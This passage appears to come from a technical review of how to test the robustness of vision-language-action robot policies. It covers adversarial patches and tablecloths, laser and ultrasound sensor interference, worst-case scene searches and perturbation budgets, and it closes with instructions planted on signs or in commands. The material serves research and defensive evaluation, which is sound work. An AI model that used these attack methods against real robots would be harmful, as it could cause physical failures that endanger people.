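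Similar model names may also cause confusion. Lu, Yu and colleagues use "OpenVLA-oft-w" for the model trained on all four suites, while *LIBERO-Plus* uses "OpenVLA-OFT_w" for a version without a wrist camera. Anyone comparing the two papers should check which cameras each model used before attributing a difference in results to training.

The effect on π0 was small. Success fell by two percentage points on Object, five on Spatial, seven on Long and ten on Goal. With 400 episodes per condition, chance would seldom produce an average gap of six points. But the supplement to *When Robots Obey the Patch* includes no random patch in its π0 comparison, and random noise lowered OpenVLA's success by almost five points in Wang and colleagues' tests. Some or all of π0's drop could therefore come from having a patch in the picture, whatever its pattern. π0 succeeded in 88.5% of episodes with the best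 older patch and 86.0% with the new one, a difference too small to establish that the new method transfers better to this model.

Lu, Yu and colleagues explain transfer through similarities in how models encode pictures. In their measurements, a linear formula accounted for about 65% of the variation in one model's features, given the other model's features for the same pictures. If the formula holds up to a remainder, then

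shift in target ≥ σ × shift in source − r

Here σ is the smallest factor by which the formula can scale a shift, and r is the most that the remainder can change. Two similar models may have a large σ and a small r, in which case a patch that strongly disturbs one model's features must also disturb the other's. For dissimilar models, the right-hand side can fall below zero, and then the formula doesn't guarantee any shift in the other model's features. Even a guaranteed shift doesn't mean the robot will fail its task.

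### A tablecloth that both cameras can see

π0's small drop does not show that it resists transferred attacks in general. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RefCloth*, calculated a pattern for a 60 × 40 cm tablecloth on OpenVLA-OFT and then used the same cloth, unchanged, against π0 and π0.5. This was again in simulation. The attacker controls only the cloth's colours, which may differ from a plain base colour by up to 64/255, and needs no access to the target model or its camera feed.

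The cloth with the calculated pattern reduced π0's average success rate from 89.75% to 13.25% and π0.5's from 94.00% to 49.00%. With a plain cloth, the rates were 75.75% and 92.75%. With random patterns of similar strength and smoothness, they were 56.00% and 86.42%. The calculated pattern therefore lowered the success rate by about 43 percentage points more than a random one for π0, and about 37 points more for π0.5. These controls matter a good deal for π0 because it is sensitive to almost any cloth. On the Long suite, a plain cloth cut its success rate from 79% to 43%.

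Several differences could explain why the cloth worked and the UPA-RFAS patch hardly did. The source models were different, and the cloth is much larger, filling 55.7% of the wrist camera's picture and 14.3% of the main camera's in one illustrated scene. The cloth also appears in both pictures at once, from two consistent angles.

Liu, Li and colleagues tested the pattern in each camera's picture separately and in both, running π0.5 on the Object suite for 100 episodes per condition. The robot succeeded 98% of the time with a plain cloth in both pictures, 88% with the pattern in only the main picture, 75% with it in only the wrist picture, and 34% with it in both. The combined drop was 64 points, compared with 33 for the two separate drops added together. A test that alters only one camera's picture may therefore greatly underestimate the effect of an object that both cameras can see.

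A wrist camera's view also changes as the arm moves. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes placing a patterned object in the scene of a robot with such a camera. When the design didn't encourage the robot to keep the object in view, the disturbance was intermittent and the policy could recover after the object left the view. Software that pastes a patch at the same position in every image doesn't reproduce this effect, because the patch is always visible.

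### White-box results and transfer results

In a white-box test, someone with the model's weights searches for a change, within stated limits, that makes the model fail. One clear success shows that the tested setup is vulnerable. A failed search is much weaker evidence that no such change exists, because a better method might succeed, as *FreezeVLA* found with π0.

A transfer test measures whether a change developed on one model also works on another. The result depends on both models, so a low transfer rate may mean only that they are dissimilar. Wang and colleagues' patch produced a 100% failure rate in a white-box test on OpenVLA. When Lu, Yu and colleagues tried the same patch on π0, the model still succeeded in 91.5% of episodes, compared with 92.0% without a patch. Neither result would have been a good prediction of the patch's effect on the other model.

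White-box results are usually more relevant for public models, and transfer results for a company's private model, though testing with a single source model isn't enough to show that an attack won't transfer. If the private model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the large drops for OpenVLA-OFT are more relevant than the small one for π0.

Access can also be limited in time. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) considers an attacker who can use only the first part of the robot's run. Two attackers with access to the same model weights may therefore have different information for making a patch.

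### Interference with the sensor itself

An attacker can also corrupt the camera image without knowing the policy, its training data or the type of sensor. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues studied six ways to interfere with a camera and two with a microphone. The attacker needs suitable equipment within range, but unlike a sticker, the equipment can be switched on and off during a task.

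The camera attacks exploit different parts of the hardware. A strong laser can saturate the light sensor, while a flickering one leaves coloured stripes, because many cameras record a picture row by row. A projector can add a false image. Electromagnetic interference with the cable can cause stripes or join parts of two frames. In a camera with image stabilisation, ultrasound can make the motion sensor register false movement, and the camera blurs the picture by correcting for it.

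Lu, Chen and colleagues recorded some of these effects with real equipment and modelled others on earlier research. They added the effects to LIBERO images at three strengths and tested four models on them. The table gives average success rates across the four suites at the highest strength.

| Interference | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
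| Laser blinding | 0.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 | 61.3 |
| Projected image | 39.3 | 93.3 | 91.2 | 84.2 |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 5.9 | 83.0 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| Coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference | 46.3 | 96.1 | 93.2 | 84.1 |
| Joined frames | 2.2 | 66.4 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 0.0 | 44.6 | 61.4 | 67.9 |

OpenVLA did far worse than the others. Lu, Chen and colleagues say the others were more resilient mainly because they use several cameras, and in OpenVLA-OFT's case also because it uses the robot's joint readings. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their training and in how they produce actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using several cameras.

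The averages combine very different results across tasks. Under the strongest laser blinding, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 87.8% of the time on Spatial and 5.6% on Object. Results also depend on the strength of the laser pattern. The strongest version gives the pattern a weight of 0.9, which leaves little of the scene visible, so failures are unsurprising. At a weight of 0.5, π0 still succeeded in 91.7% of episodes.

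None of these effects is calculated from a model's weights, so the results measure how well a policy copes with damaged images. A policy that copes well could still fail when someone adds a pattern calculated from its weights. The simulated results also look optimistic compared with the ten-trial tests on a physical arm, where the success rate was often zero.

The microphone attacks change the instruction, because speech recognition turns the sound into text. One drowns out the user's command, and the other adds a competing command. Losing the command reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 10.2% on the Goal suite but only to 97.6% on Object, where the scene usually reveals the task. π0 averaged 18.5% without a usable command and 78.3% with the competing one. It evidently needs some text to work, so it can't be resisting the competing command simply by ignoring language. OpenVLA-OFT showed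 the opposite pattern, with the competing command reducing its success rate to 7% on Spatial and zero on the other suites.

### Ordinary changes of viewpoint, light and layout

A robot's view can change without an attack, for example when its camera slips on its mount or somebody moves a lamp. *LIBERO-Plus* contains 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, sorted into five levels of difficulty. Most of its seven kinds of change have a physical equivalent.

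In its initial analysis, *LIBERO-Plus* reports that success rates fell from about 95% to below 30% under some changes of viewpoint or starting pose. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. The paper calls the changes modest, but only some of them are. The camera may turn by as little as 2°, or it may move to twice its original distance or swing around the scene by a large angle.

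Later results for the same model are much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists π0's original scores on the finished benchmark beside a rerun. Success with a moved camera rose from 13.8% in the original results to 61.0% in the rerun, and success from a different starting pose rose from 6.0% to 40.8%. The clean success rates were similar, at 94.2% and 91.3%, so two versions of a model can perform similarly in clean tests but differ in robustness. In the same comparison, π0.5 succeeded 75.4% of the time with a moved camera and 77.5% from a different starting pose. The early figures therefore don't describe newer models well, although camera position is still π0.5's weakest category.

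*LIBERO-Plus* moves only the main camera, which faces the table, and leaves the wrist camera's mounting unchanged, so some policies can rely on the wrist camera instead. With the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time, while the version without a wrist camera succeeded 16.8% of the time. In another test, the researchers replaced the main camera's picture with a black one. Three models that still had the wrist picture succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time, but they nearly always failed when both pictures were black.

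Testing how well a policy handles a changed view from the main camera may therefore require removing the wrist camera's image. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) removes it during both training and testing, because the policy could otherwise use the undisturbed view as a shortcut. The resulting success rates aren't comparable with ordinary LIBERO-Plus scores. Leaving the wrist camera on makes more sense when estimating how a complete robot will behave.

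Training on varied scenes can fix some of these weaknesses. *LIBERO-Plus* trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and the model's success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its success rate from a different starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. A high score may therefore reflect training on the same kinds of change as the test, and improvement in one category doesn't imply much about another.

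### Searching for the worst ordinary change

Random variation can miss rare conditions that cause many failures. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, searched for such conditions in LIBERO by changing three things: the rotation of important objects, a light source and the position of an everyday image, such as a barcode, on the table. The light has a centre (x, y), a spread σ and a strength I, and its brightness at a point z is

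L(z) = I · exp(−‖z − (x, y)‖² / 2σ²)

so it is brightest in the centre and fades smoothly outwards. The image on the table keeps its normal appearance, because the search changes only its position.

The black-box search starts with a range of settings, runs the policy on a sample of them, and shifts the range toward the settings that disturbed the policy most. Settings score higher when they make the robot's actions point away from those in a clean run, and they get a large bonus if the task fails, because a robot can take a different path and still succeed. Each search used 50 rounds of 10 samples. That many trial runs would be hard to arrange secretly on somebody else's robot.

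The table shows average failure rates, first for random settings and then for the worst settings that the search found.

| Model | No change | Rotated objects: random / worst | Light: random / worst | Image on table: random / worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 56.0 / 83.0 | 38.0 / 63.0 | 33.0 / 71.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42.0 / 68.0 | 26.0 / 48.0 | 21.0 / 56.0 |
| UniVLA | 7.3 | 49.5 / 88.0 | 12.5 / 34.5 | 14.3 / 63.8 |
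| π0.5 | 4.0 | 35.0 / 86.0 | 5.0 / 12.0 | 12.0 / 46.0 |

With an ordinary image on the table, π0.5 failed in 12% of random tests but 46% of tests at the worst positions, so random testing alone would have made it look fairly safe. An attacker could choose one of these positions without designing a special pattern. Light had much less effect on π0.5, even after the search.

The figures for rotated objects are harder to interpret. Liu, Ruan and colleagues allowed every orientation, including a cup lying on its side, and some orientations may make an object very difficult or impossible for the gripper to pick up. A failure in those cases wouldn't show that the policy had processed the image incorrectly. A tester could separate the two explanations by checking whether a person steering the same arm can still complete the task.

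The worst conditions were also quite specific. When the researchers made the range of rotations ten times wider, π0.5's failure rate on the Spatial suite fell from 98% to 18%. For the image on the table, it fell from 75% to 17%. Both lower rates match those for random perturbations of the same kind. A failure rate from this kind of search is therefore closer to the risk when somebody deliberately arranges the scene than to the chance that the robot will fail in an ordinary kitchen.

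### Why one test cannot stand in for another

A policy can do well on one kind of visual test and badly on another. In *ΔWAM*'s comparison, X-VLA succeeded 89.7% of the time from a different starting pose but only 23.4% of the time with a moved camera. π0 succeeded 91.2% of the time against the strongest projected image in *Phantom Menace* but only 13.25% of the time against the *RefCloth* pattern. The two π0 results come from different training runs, so the exact difference between them means little, but it would be unwise to infer one from the other.

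Part of the reason is that the tests require different things of the policy. A patch that hides nothing leaves the correct movement unchanged, so the policy only has to ignore it. If the robot starts in a different pose or the bottle is moved, the correct movement changes too. A policy that has mostly memorised one path may therefore ignore a patch but fail when the bottle is moved. If the camera is moved, the arm should still follow the same path, but everything appears at a new position in the image.

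The methods of choosing a change also differ. Random variation estimates how often a policy fails within a stated range, whereas a calculated patch or a search looks for cases that may be very rare within that range. A policy that fails in 5% of random lighting conditions could still fail much more often against a skilled attacker, and one that fails every time with a calculated patch could still cope well with a new lamp.

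Testing ordinary changes one at a time can miss failures that occur when they are combined. For example, a robot that tolerates a dim lamp and a shifted camera separately may still fail when it encounters both. If two changes have independent effects, and one leaves 80% of the usual successes while the other leaves 50%, both together should leave 40%. *LIBERO-Plus* tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each pair, and consistently found fewer successes than independent effects would produce.

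## How strong a visual perturbation must be

A policy that keeps working under attack may be resistant, or the attack may have been too weak to test it. To tell which, testers need to know how strong the perturbation was. No single number describes this strength, because it depends on how far each pixel may change, how much of the picture changes and where, how many of the robot's pictures the attack reaches, and how well the pattern was optimised. An attack can be strong in one of these respects and still fail because it is weak in another.

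### What a pixel budget allows

A camera picture usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Software for neural networks often rescales these to run from 0 to 1, so one brightness level becomes 1/255, or about 0.4% of the range. The usual limit on a perturbation δ is

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The left side is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 3/255, a red value of 120 can become anything from 117 to 123, and with ε = 1/255, anything from 119 to 121. Few people would notice either change, but a 224 × 224 pixel image has 150,528 such values, and the attacker can choose whether to raise or lower each one.

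One level is also the smallest change that an ordinary picture file can hold. Attack software calculates in fractions, so a perturbation passed straight to the network may contain fractional changes that no real camera stream could carry. The tester should round the altered picture to whole numbers before the policy receives it, or state that they did not. Rounding probably matters little at 3/255, but it could change the result at 1/255.

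A second kind of limit applies to the average change. The root-mean-square (RMS) size of a perturbation in a picture H pixels high and W pixels wide is

RMS(δ) = √( Σ δ² / 3HW ) ≤ η

where the sum runs over all pixels and all three colours. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, set both limits, with ε at 3/255 or less and η at 0.02. The average change can never exceed the largest one, and 3/255 is only about 0.012, so the second limit had no effect in their tests. It would start to matter at an ε of just over 5/255. Readers who see two limits in a report might assume that the attack was more restricted than it was.

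The RMS size is more useful for comparing a patch with a change to the whole picture. A patch 32 pixels across covers 2% of a 224 × 224 picture. If it changes every value inside it by half the brightness range, its RMS size is about 0.07, six times the largest RMS size that a 3/255 budget allows for a change to the whole picture.

### One policy at three budgets

Pan and colleagues attacked π0.5 on three tasks from LIBERO's Spatial suite, with full access to the model's weights. Their baseline attack searches for a pattern that shifts the robot's next actions. The stronger attack also disturbs the intermediate steps through which a flow-matching policy turns noise into actions. Both used 40 rounds of optimisation per image and otherwise the same settings, so the comparison isolates the effect of disturbing those steps.

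The table gives the drop, which is the clean success rate minus the success rate under attack. A drop of 1 would mean a policy that always succeeded now always fails.

| Task | Budget ε | Drop, baseline attack | Drop, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/255 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2/255 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1/255 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 2/255 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1/255 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
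| 3 | 1/255 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

On task 2, a tester who ran only the baseline attack at 1/255 would have reported no effect. Raising the budget by one brightness level, to 2/255, lowered the same policy's success rate by 22 percentage points. On task 1, both attacks caused nearly every episode to fail at 3/255, so a tester who used only that budget could not have told which attack was stronger.

The threshold also depends on the task. At 2/255, the stronger attack caused a drop of 0.91 on task 1 but only 0.35 on task 2, with the same policy and the same amount of optimisation. A budget that breaks one task is therefore a poor estimate of what the policy can withstand in general. The sweep is also incomplete. Even the lowest budget tested on task 1 had an effect, and the highest budgets tested on tasks 2 and 3 were well below saturation, the point at which nearly every episode fails.

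Each of these figures comes from fewer than 50 episodes, so a gap as small as the one between 0.87 and 0.91 could easily be chance. Pan and colleagues started with ten seeds and excluded any with a clean success rate below 0.8, which left eight or nine. They state that they ran three episodes per seed, but the drops they show for single seeds are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests five.

Random noise at 3/255 caused no drop on task 1, so the attack's damage came from its pattern and not from the mere presence of a disturbance. The comparison slightly favours the attack because the noise moved each value by a uniformly random amount within the budget ε. Such noise has an RMS size of only about 0.58 ε, whereas an optimised pattern usually pushes many values close to the limit. Moving every value by exactly ε in a random direction would give a closer match, but seems unlikely to turn a drop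 of 0.00 into anything near 0.98.

These attacks also get their strength from repeated computation, which the budget doesn't measure. The software calculated a new pattern each time the policy took a new picture, which happened after every five actions. An episode of 100 actions would need 20 patterns and 800 rounds of optimisation. A simulator can pause during each calculation, but a physical robot would keep moving, so an attacker would have to finish each calculation before the policy acted.

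### When poor optimisation hides the effect

Pan and colleagues also tried an optimised attack called CW-L2, which penalises the overall size of the change. At 3/255, where the other two attacks caused a drop of 0.98, CW-L2 caused none. They think the penalty kept the pattern too weak to disturb the task. A team that tested only CW-L2 and random noise would have seen no drop from either, which would have looked like good evidence that π0.5 was robust. *FreezeVLA*'s results could be misread in the same way, because a standard method almost never froze π0.

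Stopping the optimisation early has a similar effect. In earlier runs with three rounds instead of 40, even the stronger attack caused a drop of only about 0.07. Those runs used larger budgets than the later ones, so the extra budget didn't make up for the shorter optimisation.

A tester can check whether a perturbation is under-optimised by adding optimisation steps until its effect stops growing. When Wang and colleagues made their patches for OpenVLA, the error in the robot's actions rose with the number of steps and then began to level off, and they chose a setting near that point. Without such a curve, a tester can't easily tell whether a weak result is due to a robust policy or too few steps.

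How much of an episode the attacker can work from also matters. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* compares patches calculated from the first 10 steps of an episode with patches calculated from the first 30. Against a VLA called Hume, attack success rates ranged across suites from 52% to 69% with 10 steps and from 82% to 86% with 30.

Aiming for a larger movement can make an attack less disruptive. Wang and colleagues' targeted patches push one part of the action towards a chosen value. In their supplement, patches that aimed for half of the largest possible movement led to failure in 82.5% or 87.8% of episodes, depending on the direction. Patches that aimed for the full movement led to failure in 78.4% or 74.2%. The more extreme target was probably harder to reach, since the actions also ended up further from it.

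### Checking that gradients reach the picture

White-box attacks depend on the gradient, which measures how fast and in which direction the model's output would change if each pixel value changed slightly. The software calculates it by working backwards through every operation between the output and the picture. Rounding the picture to whole numbers or picking the most probable token makes the gradient zero, because a tiny change in the input usually leaves the result unchanged. A zero gradient doesn't show how to change the pixels, so the software may return a pattern no better than noise, without an error message.

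Pan and colleagues checked for this by logging the share of gradient values that were not zero at each step. For their main attack, it was 100% with every seed. The check takes very little effort, and a tester should do it before interpreting a null result. It can't catch every fault, though. CW-L2 ran through the same code, also with working gradients, and still had no effect. Its patterns had barely changed the policy's actions, which suggests that the attack was weak, not that the robot recovered well.

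Pan and colleagues write that, for robots, "evaluation protocol determines conclusions as much as the attack itself". Researchers learned this on image classifiers long before anyone attacked a VLA. Pan and colleagues trace the lesson to papers such as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. Gradients are obfuscated when a model's design hides or distorts them, so that attacks fail although the model is still vulnerable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini and colleagues, belongs to the same literature.

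### Patch size and position

Larger patches generally do more damage. Wang and colleagues tested one of their targeted patches on OpenVLA, covering 3%, 5%, 7% and 10% of the image, and found that failures rose markedly with size. They used 5% in their main tests as a compromise between effect and visibility. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) found the same trend for OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 with patches covering 2% to 10%.

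Lu, Yu and colleagues made patches using OpenVLA and recordings of real robots, then tested them on OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO. The table shows the share of episodes in which the robot still completed its task. Without a patch, the average was 97%.

| Patch area | Width (pixels) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 39 | 79 | 86 | 88 | 66 | 79.75 |
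| 5% | 50 | 69 | 74 | 76 | 27 | 61.50 |
| 7% | 59 | 28 | 78 | 35 | 15 | 39.00 |
| 10% | 71 | 41 | 6 | 35 | 1 | 20.75 |

Average success falls steadily as the patch grows, but the trend is uneven within individual suites. Success on Spatial rose from 28% to 41% when the patch grew from 7% to 10%, and success on Object rose slightly between 5% and 7% before it collapsed. Each patch size needs its own optimised pattern, so some of this unevenness may come from how well each optimisation worked. A tester who compared only two sizes on one suite could have concluded that larger patches are weaker.

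The source of the pictures used to calculate a patch also affected its strength, even at equal size. When Lu, Yu and colleagues calculated a 5% patch from simulated pictures, average success on the same models fell to 43.5% instead of 61.5%. This is not surprising, because simulated pictures are closer to those in the test, but it means that patch size alone doesn't fully describe an attack's strength.

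Lu, Yu and colleagues also report no random patch at each size for comparison. A patch that covers a tenth of the image may hide the bowl or the gripper, so part of the drop in success may come from the blocked view rather than the patch's pattern.

The effect of a meaningless patch seems to depend heavily on its position. Random noise patches of the same size raised OpenVLA's average failure rate by about five percentage points in Wang and colleagues' tests, but by about 21 points in Xu and colleagues'. Position could explain much of this difference, because Wang and colleagues kept their patches off the important objects, while Xu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may sometimes cover one. A random patch is therefore a fair control only if it is in the same place as the optimised patch.

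Xu and colleagues' figures show how much the control can change the interpretation. These are average failure rates over the four suites:

| Model | No patch (%) | Random patch (%) | Optimised patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 |
| π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 |

More than a quarter of the rise in OpenVLA's failures would have happened with a meaningless patch, compared with about 15% for π0. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a wrist camera, and Xu and colleagues gave each camera its own patch, so the total change to those two models' input was larger than for OpenVLA.

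### The claim that flow-matching policies are robust

In these results π0 looks considerably more robust than the other two models. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar view in *RobustVLA*, which tested OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 in LIBERO with 17 kinds of disturbance to the images, instructions, surroundings and actions. π0 did best, beating OpenVLA by 27.9 percentage points and π0-FAST by 5.1. Because π0 and π0-FAST have the same vision and language network, Guo and colleagues suggest that the difference between them comes from the way π0 generates actions.

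π0 coped well with some severe changes. It succeeded in 96.0% of episodes without a disturbance, 94.3% with varying light, 93.7% with blurred pictures and 93.1% with extra objects near the target. Heavy random noise, with a standard deviation of 70 brightness levels, brought it down to 51.4%. Its worst result on images was 20.8%, when about a tenth of the pixels took extreme values, as with a faulty sensor.

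None of the 17 disturbances was an image pattern optimised to make the policy fail. The study therefore measures how π0 copes with accidental disturbances, and the noise result shows how little that reveals about an attack. π0 still succeeded half the time under noise with a standard deviation of 70 levels. On Pan and colleagues' main task, its successor π0.5 failed almost every time when an optimised pattern changed each pixel value by at most three levels, a budget of 3/255. By RMS, the noise was about 23 times as large as the most that budget permits. The models and tasks differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the gap is very large.

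The ranking may not hold for other accidents either. In the *Phantom Menace* sensor tests, π0-FAST did somewhat better than π0 against strong laser blinding and blur.

Tae and Lee set out to challenge the idea that flow-matching policies are robust, citing Guo and colleagues' benchmark as their starting point. They suspected that earlier patches did poorly against π0 because their designers ignored how it builds an action from random noise in ten steps. Their method, DRIFT, calculates the patch against that process. They compared it with a random patch and with their own versions of two older methods, Wang and colleagues' largest-error attack and Xu and colleagues' attack on image features. Every patch covered the area over the gripper in the wrist camera's picture.

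Tae and Lee define attack success rate as the share of the clean success rate that the attack removes. If success falls from 80% to 40%, the attack success rate is 50%. The averages below cover four suites with 100 episodes each, repeated with three seeds. The clean success rate was 95.0% for π0 and 97.3% for π0.5.

| Patch | π0: width (pixels) | π0: attack success (%) | π0.5: width (pixels) | π0.5: attack success (%) |
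|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32 | 3.7 | 64 | 6.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 32 | 13.2 | 64 | 30.5 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 64 | 25.3 | 64 | 1.5 |
| DRIFT | 32 | 99.8 | 64 | 99.3 |

On π0, an adversarial patch covering 2% of one camera's image made the robot fail nearly every task it could otherwise do. A random patch in the same place had almost no effect, so the failures can't be due to the patch hiding the gripper. The adversarial patch was calculated from frames in the Spatial suite alone, but it worked just as well on the other three suites. π0.5 was harder to break and needed a patch 64 pixels wide, or about 8% of the image.

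The older methods would have made the same models look much more robust. Xu and colleagues' method had no useful effect on π0 at 32 pixels, so Tae and Lee gave it a patch with four times the area, and it still reached only 25.3%. On π0.5 it did no better than random pixels, so anyone who used that method alone, even with a proper control, could have reported that optimising the patch made no difference.

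On the Spatial suite, Wang and colleagues' method had a mean of 34.7% against π0.5, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points over three seeds. With only three values, a spread that wide means that one patch broke most of the tasks and the other two broke few. An attacker would keep the strongest patch, so the average understates the threat. A tester who optimised only one patch would probably have got a weak one, so it makes sense to restart the optimisation several times and report the strongest result beside the average.

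Tae and Lee gave every method 500 rounds of optimisation, while Xu and colleagues had allowed up to 50,000. The lower limit could have made the older attack look weaker than it is. But Xu and colleagues' own results for π0, with the longer optimisation and a patch for each camera, correspond to an attack success rate of about 37% by Tae and Lee's definition. This is well above 25.3% but far below 99.8%, so the aim of the attack probably matters much more here than the number of rounds.

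Tae and Lee's variations support this. They kept the patch's size and position and the number of rounds the same, and changed only which of the ten steps the patch was meant to disturb. Attack success ranged from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

They call the earlier robustness "largely illusory", which is right about resistance to optimised attacks but too harsh a judgement of Guo and colleagues' measurements. They also tested a random patch, and π0 hardly reacted to it, which agrees with what Guo and colleagues measured.

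Attack success also depends on having the weights of the policy under attack. When Tae and Lee used a 64-pixel patch made for π0 on π0.5, the attack success rate was 8.9%, only slightly above the 6.5% for random pixels. When they used a patch made for π0.5 on π0, it was 24.7%.

### Sudden thresholds and picture compression

Tae and Lee also limited how far the patch's pixels could move from their starting colours. When this limit, ε, was 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels) or lower, attack success never exceeded 8.2%. At ε = 0.1 (about 26 levels), it was 97%. A grey patch needed roughly twice the ε of a coloured one. A tester who had tried only 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 would have seen three low results and might reasonably have stopped before trying 0.1.

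The robot's own software can weaken a perturbation before it reaches the policy. JPEG compression, for example, does this by discarding fine detail. Tae and Lee found that strong compression reduced DRIFT's attack success to between 0% and 12% on three suites, although it stayed at 16% to 21% on the Long suite. When they recalculated a patch with the compression included, attack success at a quality setting of 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%.

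Compression clearly helped, since 28.7% is far below the rate without it, but the first figure, 2%, greatly overstated the protection. If a robot compresses its camera pictures, the test should include the same compression, both when the attack software calculates the pattern and when the policy receives the picture. Testers should also remeasure the clean success rate, because compression alone can harm the policy. In Tae and Lee's runs, that rate ranged from 71% to 100%.

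### Running a strength sweep

A sensible sweep of perturbation strengths starts with the strongest. An attacker with no limit on the change could replace every camera image with a black one, and *LIBERO-Plus* found that policies nearly always fail without images. An unlimited attack on all the cameras should therefore break the policy. If it doesn't, the software is faulty or the optimisation is poor, and weaker settings aren't worth running until that is fixed. This reasoning doesn't apply to a patch, which may be too small to break the policy whatever it contains.

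The tester then reduces one dimension at a time, for instance by halving ε, until the results match those for random noise. If success changes abruptly between two settings, as it did between 0.05 and 0.1 for DRIFT, testing a few settings between them will locate the threshold. The tester should use the same starting states and seeds for every setting. Stronger settings should do at least as much damage as weaker ones, apart from chance, because any pattern allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 3/255. If the damage falls as the budget grows, the optimisation at the larger budget probably missed a more damaging pattern.

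Tests should include random noise at every perturbation strength, with the same area and position as the perturbation and about the same RMS size. This is especially important for patches, because the effect of a random patch grows with its area. It matters less for changes of one to three brightness levels, but the runs take little effort.

Testing five strengths with 50 attacked and 50 random-noise episodes each, plus one set of 50 clean episodes, takes 550 episodes. Provael's maintainer paid about three cents per episode for SmolVLA. At that rate, the test would cost about $17, excluding the cost of calculating the attacks. A fixed patch has to be calculated only once for each size. If an attack recalculates its pattern for every picture, the calculation will usually be the largest part of the total cost.

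Published attacks differ so much in the amount of optimisation that a report has to state it:

| Work | What the attack software calculates | Rounds of optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A new pattern for every picture | 40 per picture |
| Tae and Lee | One patch for all episodes | 500 |
| Lu, Yu and colleagues | One patch for all episodes | 2,000, with further steps inside each |
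| Wang and colleagues | One patch for all episodes | 2,000, with 50 steps inside each |
| Xu and colleagues | One patch per camera for all episodes | Up to 50,000 |

The number of rounds only partly measures computing effort, because some methods do more computation per round than others. One round of DRIFT runs one step of the policy's ten-step process, while one round of Wang and colleagues' method, as Tae and Lee adapted it to π0, runs all ten. The number of rounds is easier to interpret when reported with the number of restarts, the graphics card and the total running time.

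A null result is informative only if it is reported with the perturbation size, the number of rounds per picture, and the number of episodes. For example, Pan and colleagues' baseline on task 2 could accurately be summarized as "no drop at 1/255 with 40 rounds per picture," if the number of episodes were included, but "π0.5 resisted pixel attacks" would be false. The number of episodes matters because finding no drop in a few dozen episodes doesn't rule out a small effect. Stating the perturbation size would let readers see that nobody had yet tried 2/255.

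## Planting instructions in the command or the scene

An attacker can add instructions to the robot's command or place them where the robot will encounter them. Changing the command usually requires access to software, such as the robot's task queue. Instructions in the scene can come from a sign, a label, speech near a microphone or a sensor message, and placing a sign may require only access to the room.

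The two channels also need different tests, because command text normally reaches the model exactly as the attacker wrote it, whereas a sign can fail in several ways before it affects any movement. The model may not separate the two channels, however. Many planners receive the operator's command and a description of the surroundings in one long prompt, so only the layout shows which text to trust.

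### From a sign to a movement

A sign affects the robot only if a camera captures it legibly, the model reads it and treats it as an instruction, and the robot carries out that instruction. A tester who records only the final movement can't tell whether the policy ignored the sign or the camera never captured it.

| Step | How to check it | What a failure here means |
|---|---|---|
| In view | Look through the saved pictures from every camera | The test never reached the model |
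| Legible | Run text-recognition software on the picture at the size the policy receives | The sign is too small, blurred or tilted |
| Read | Ask the same model, in a separate query, to copy out the text | The model doesn't pick up text that other software can read |
| Treated as an instruction | Compare the plan with one made from a neutral sign, then put the same text in the command | The model reads the text but gives it no authority in the scene |
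| Turned into action | Compare the plan with the movement, and give the attacker's task as an ordinary command | The robot can't do the task, or other software blocked it |

Many VLAs use small pictures, in which a written note may be illegible. If a picture 224 pixels wide covers a table one metre wide, a 20-centimetre note is about 45 pixels across. A line of 20 characters then has just over two pixels per character, which is too few to form letters. A person looking at the full-size camera picture might read the note easily and wrongly conclude that the policy could too.

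Text-recognition software is only a rough guide to what a model can read. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) reports that rotating the text halved the attack success rate on a Mistral model but left GPT-4o's unchanged. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, tested four vision-language models with twelve font sizes and ten kinds of distortion. They measured the distance between a model's numerical features for a picture of a text and its features for the text itself. Attacks worked less often as this distance grew, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. They attribute the outcome to whether the model can read the text and, separately, whether it refuses to comply.

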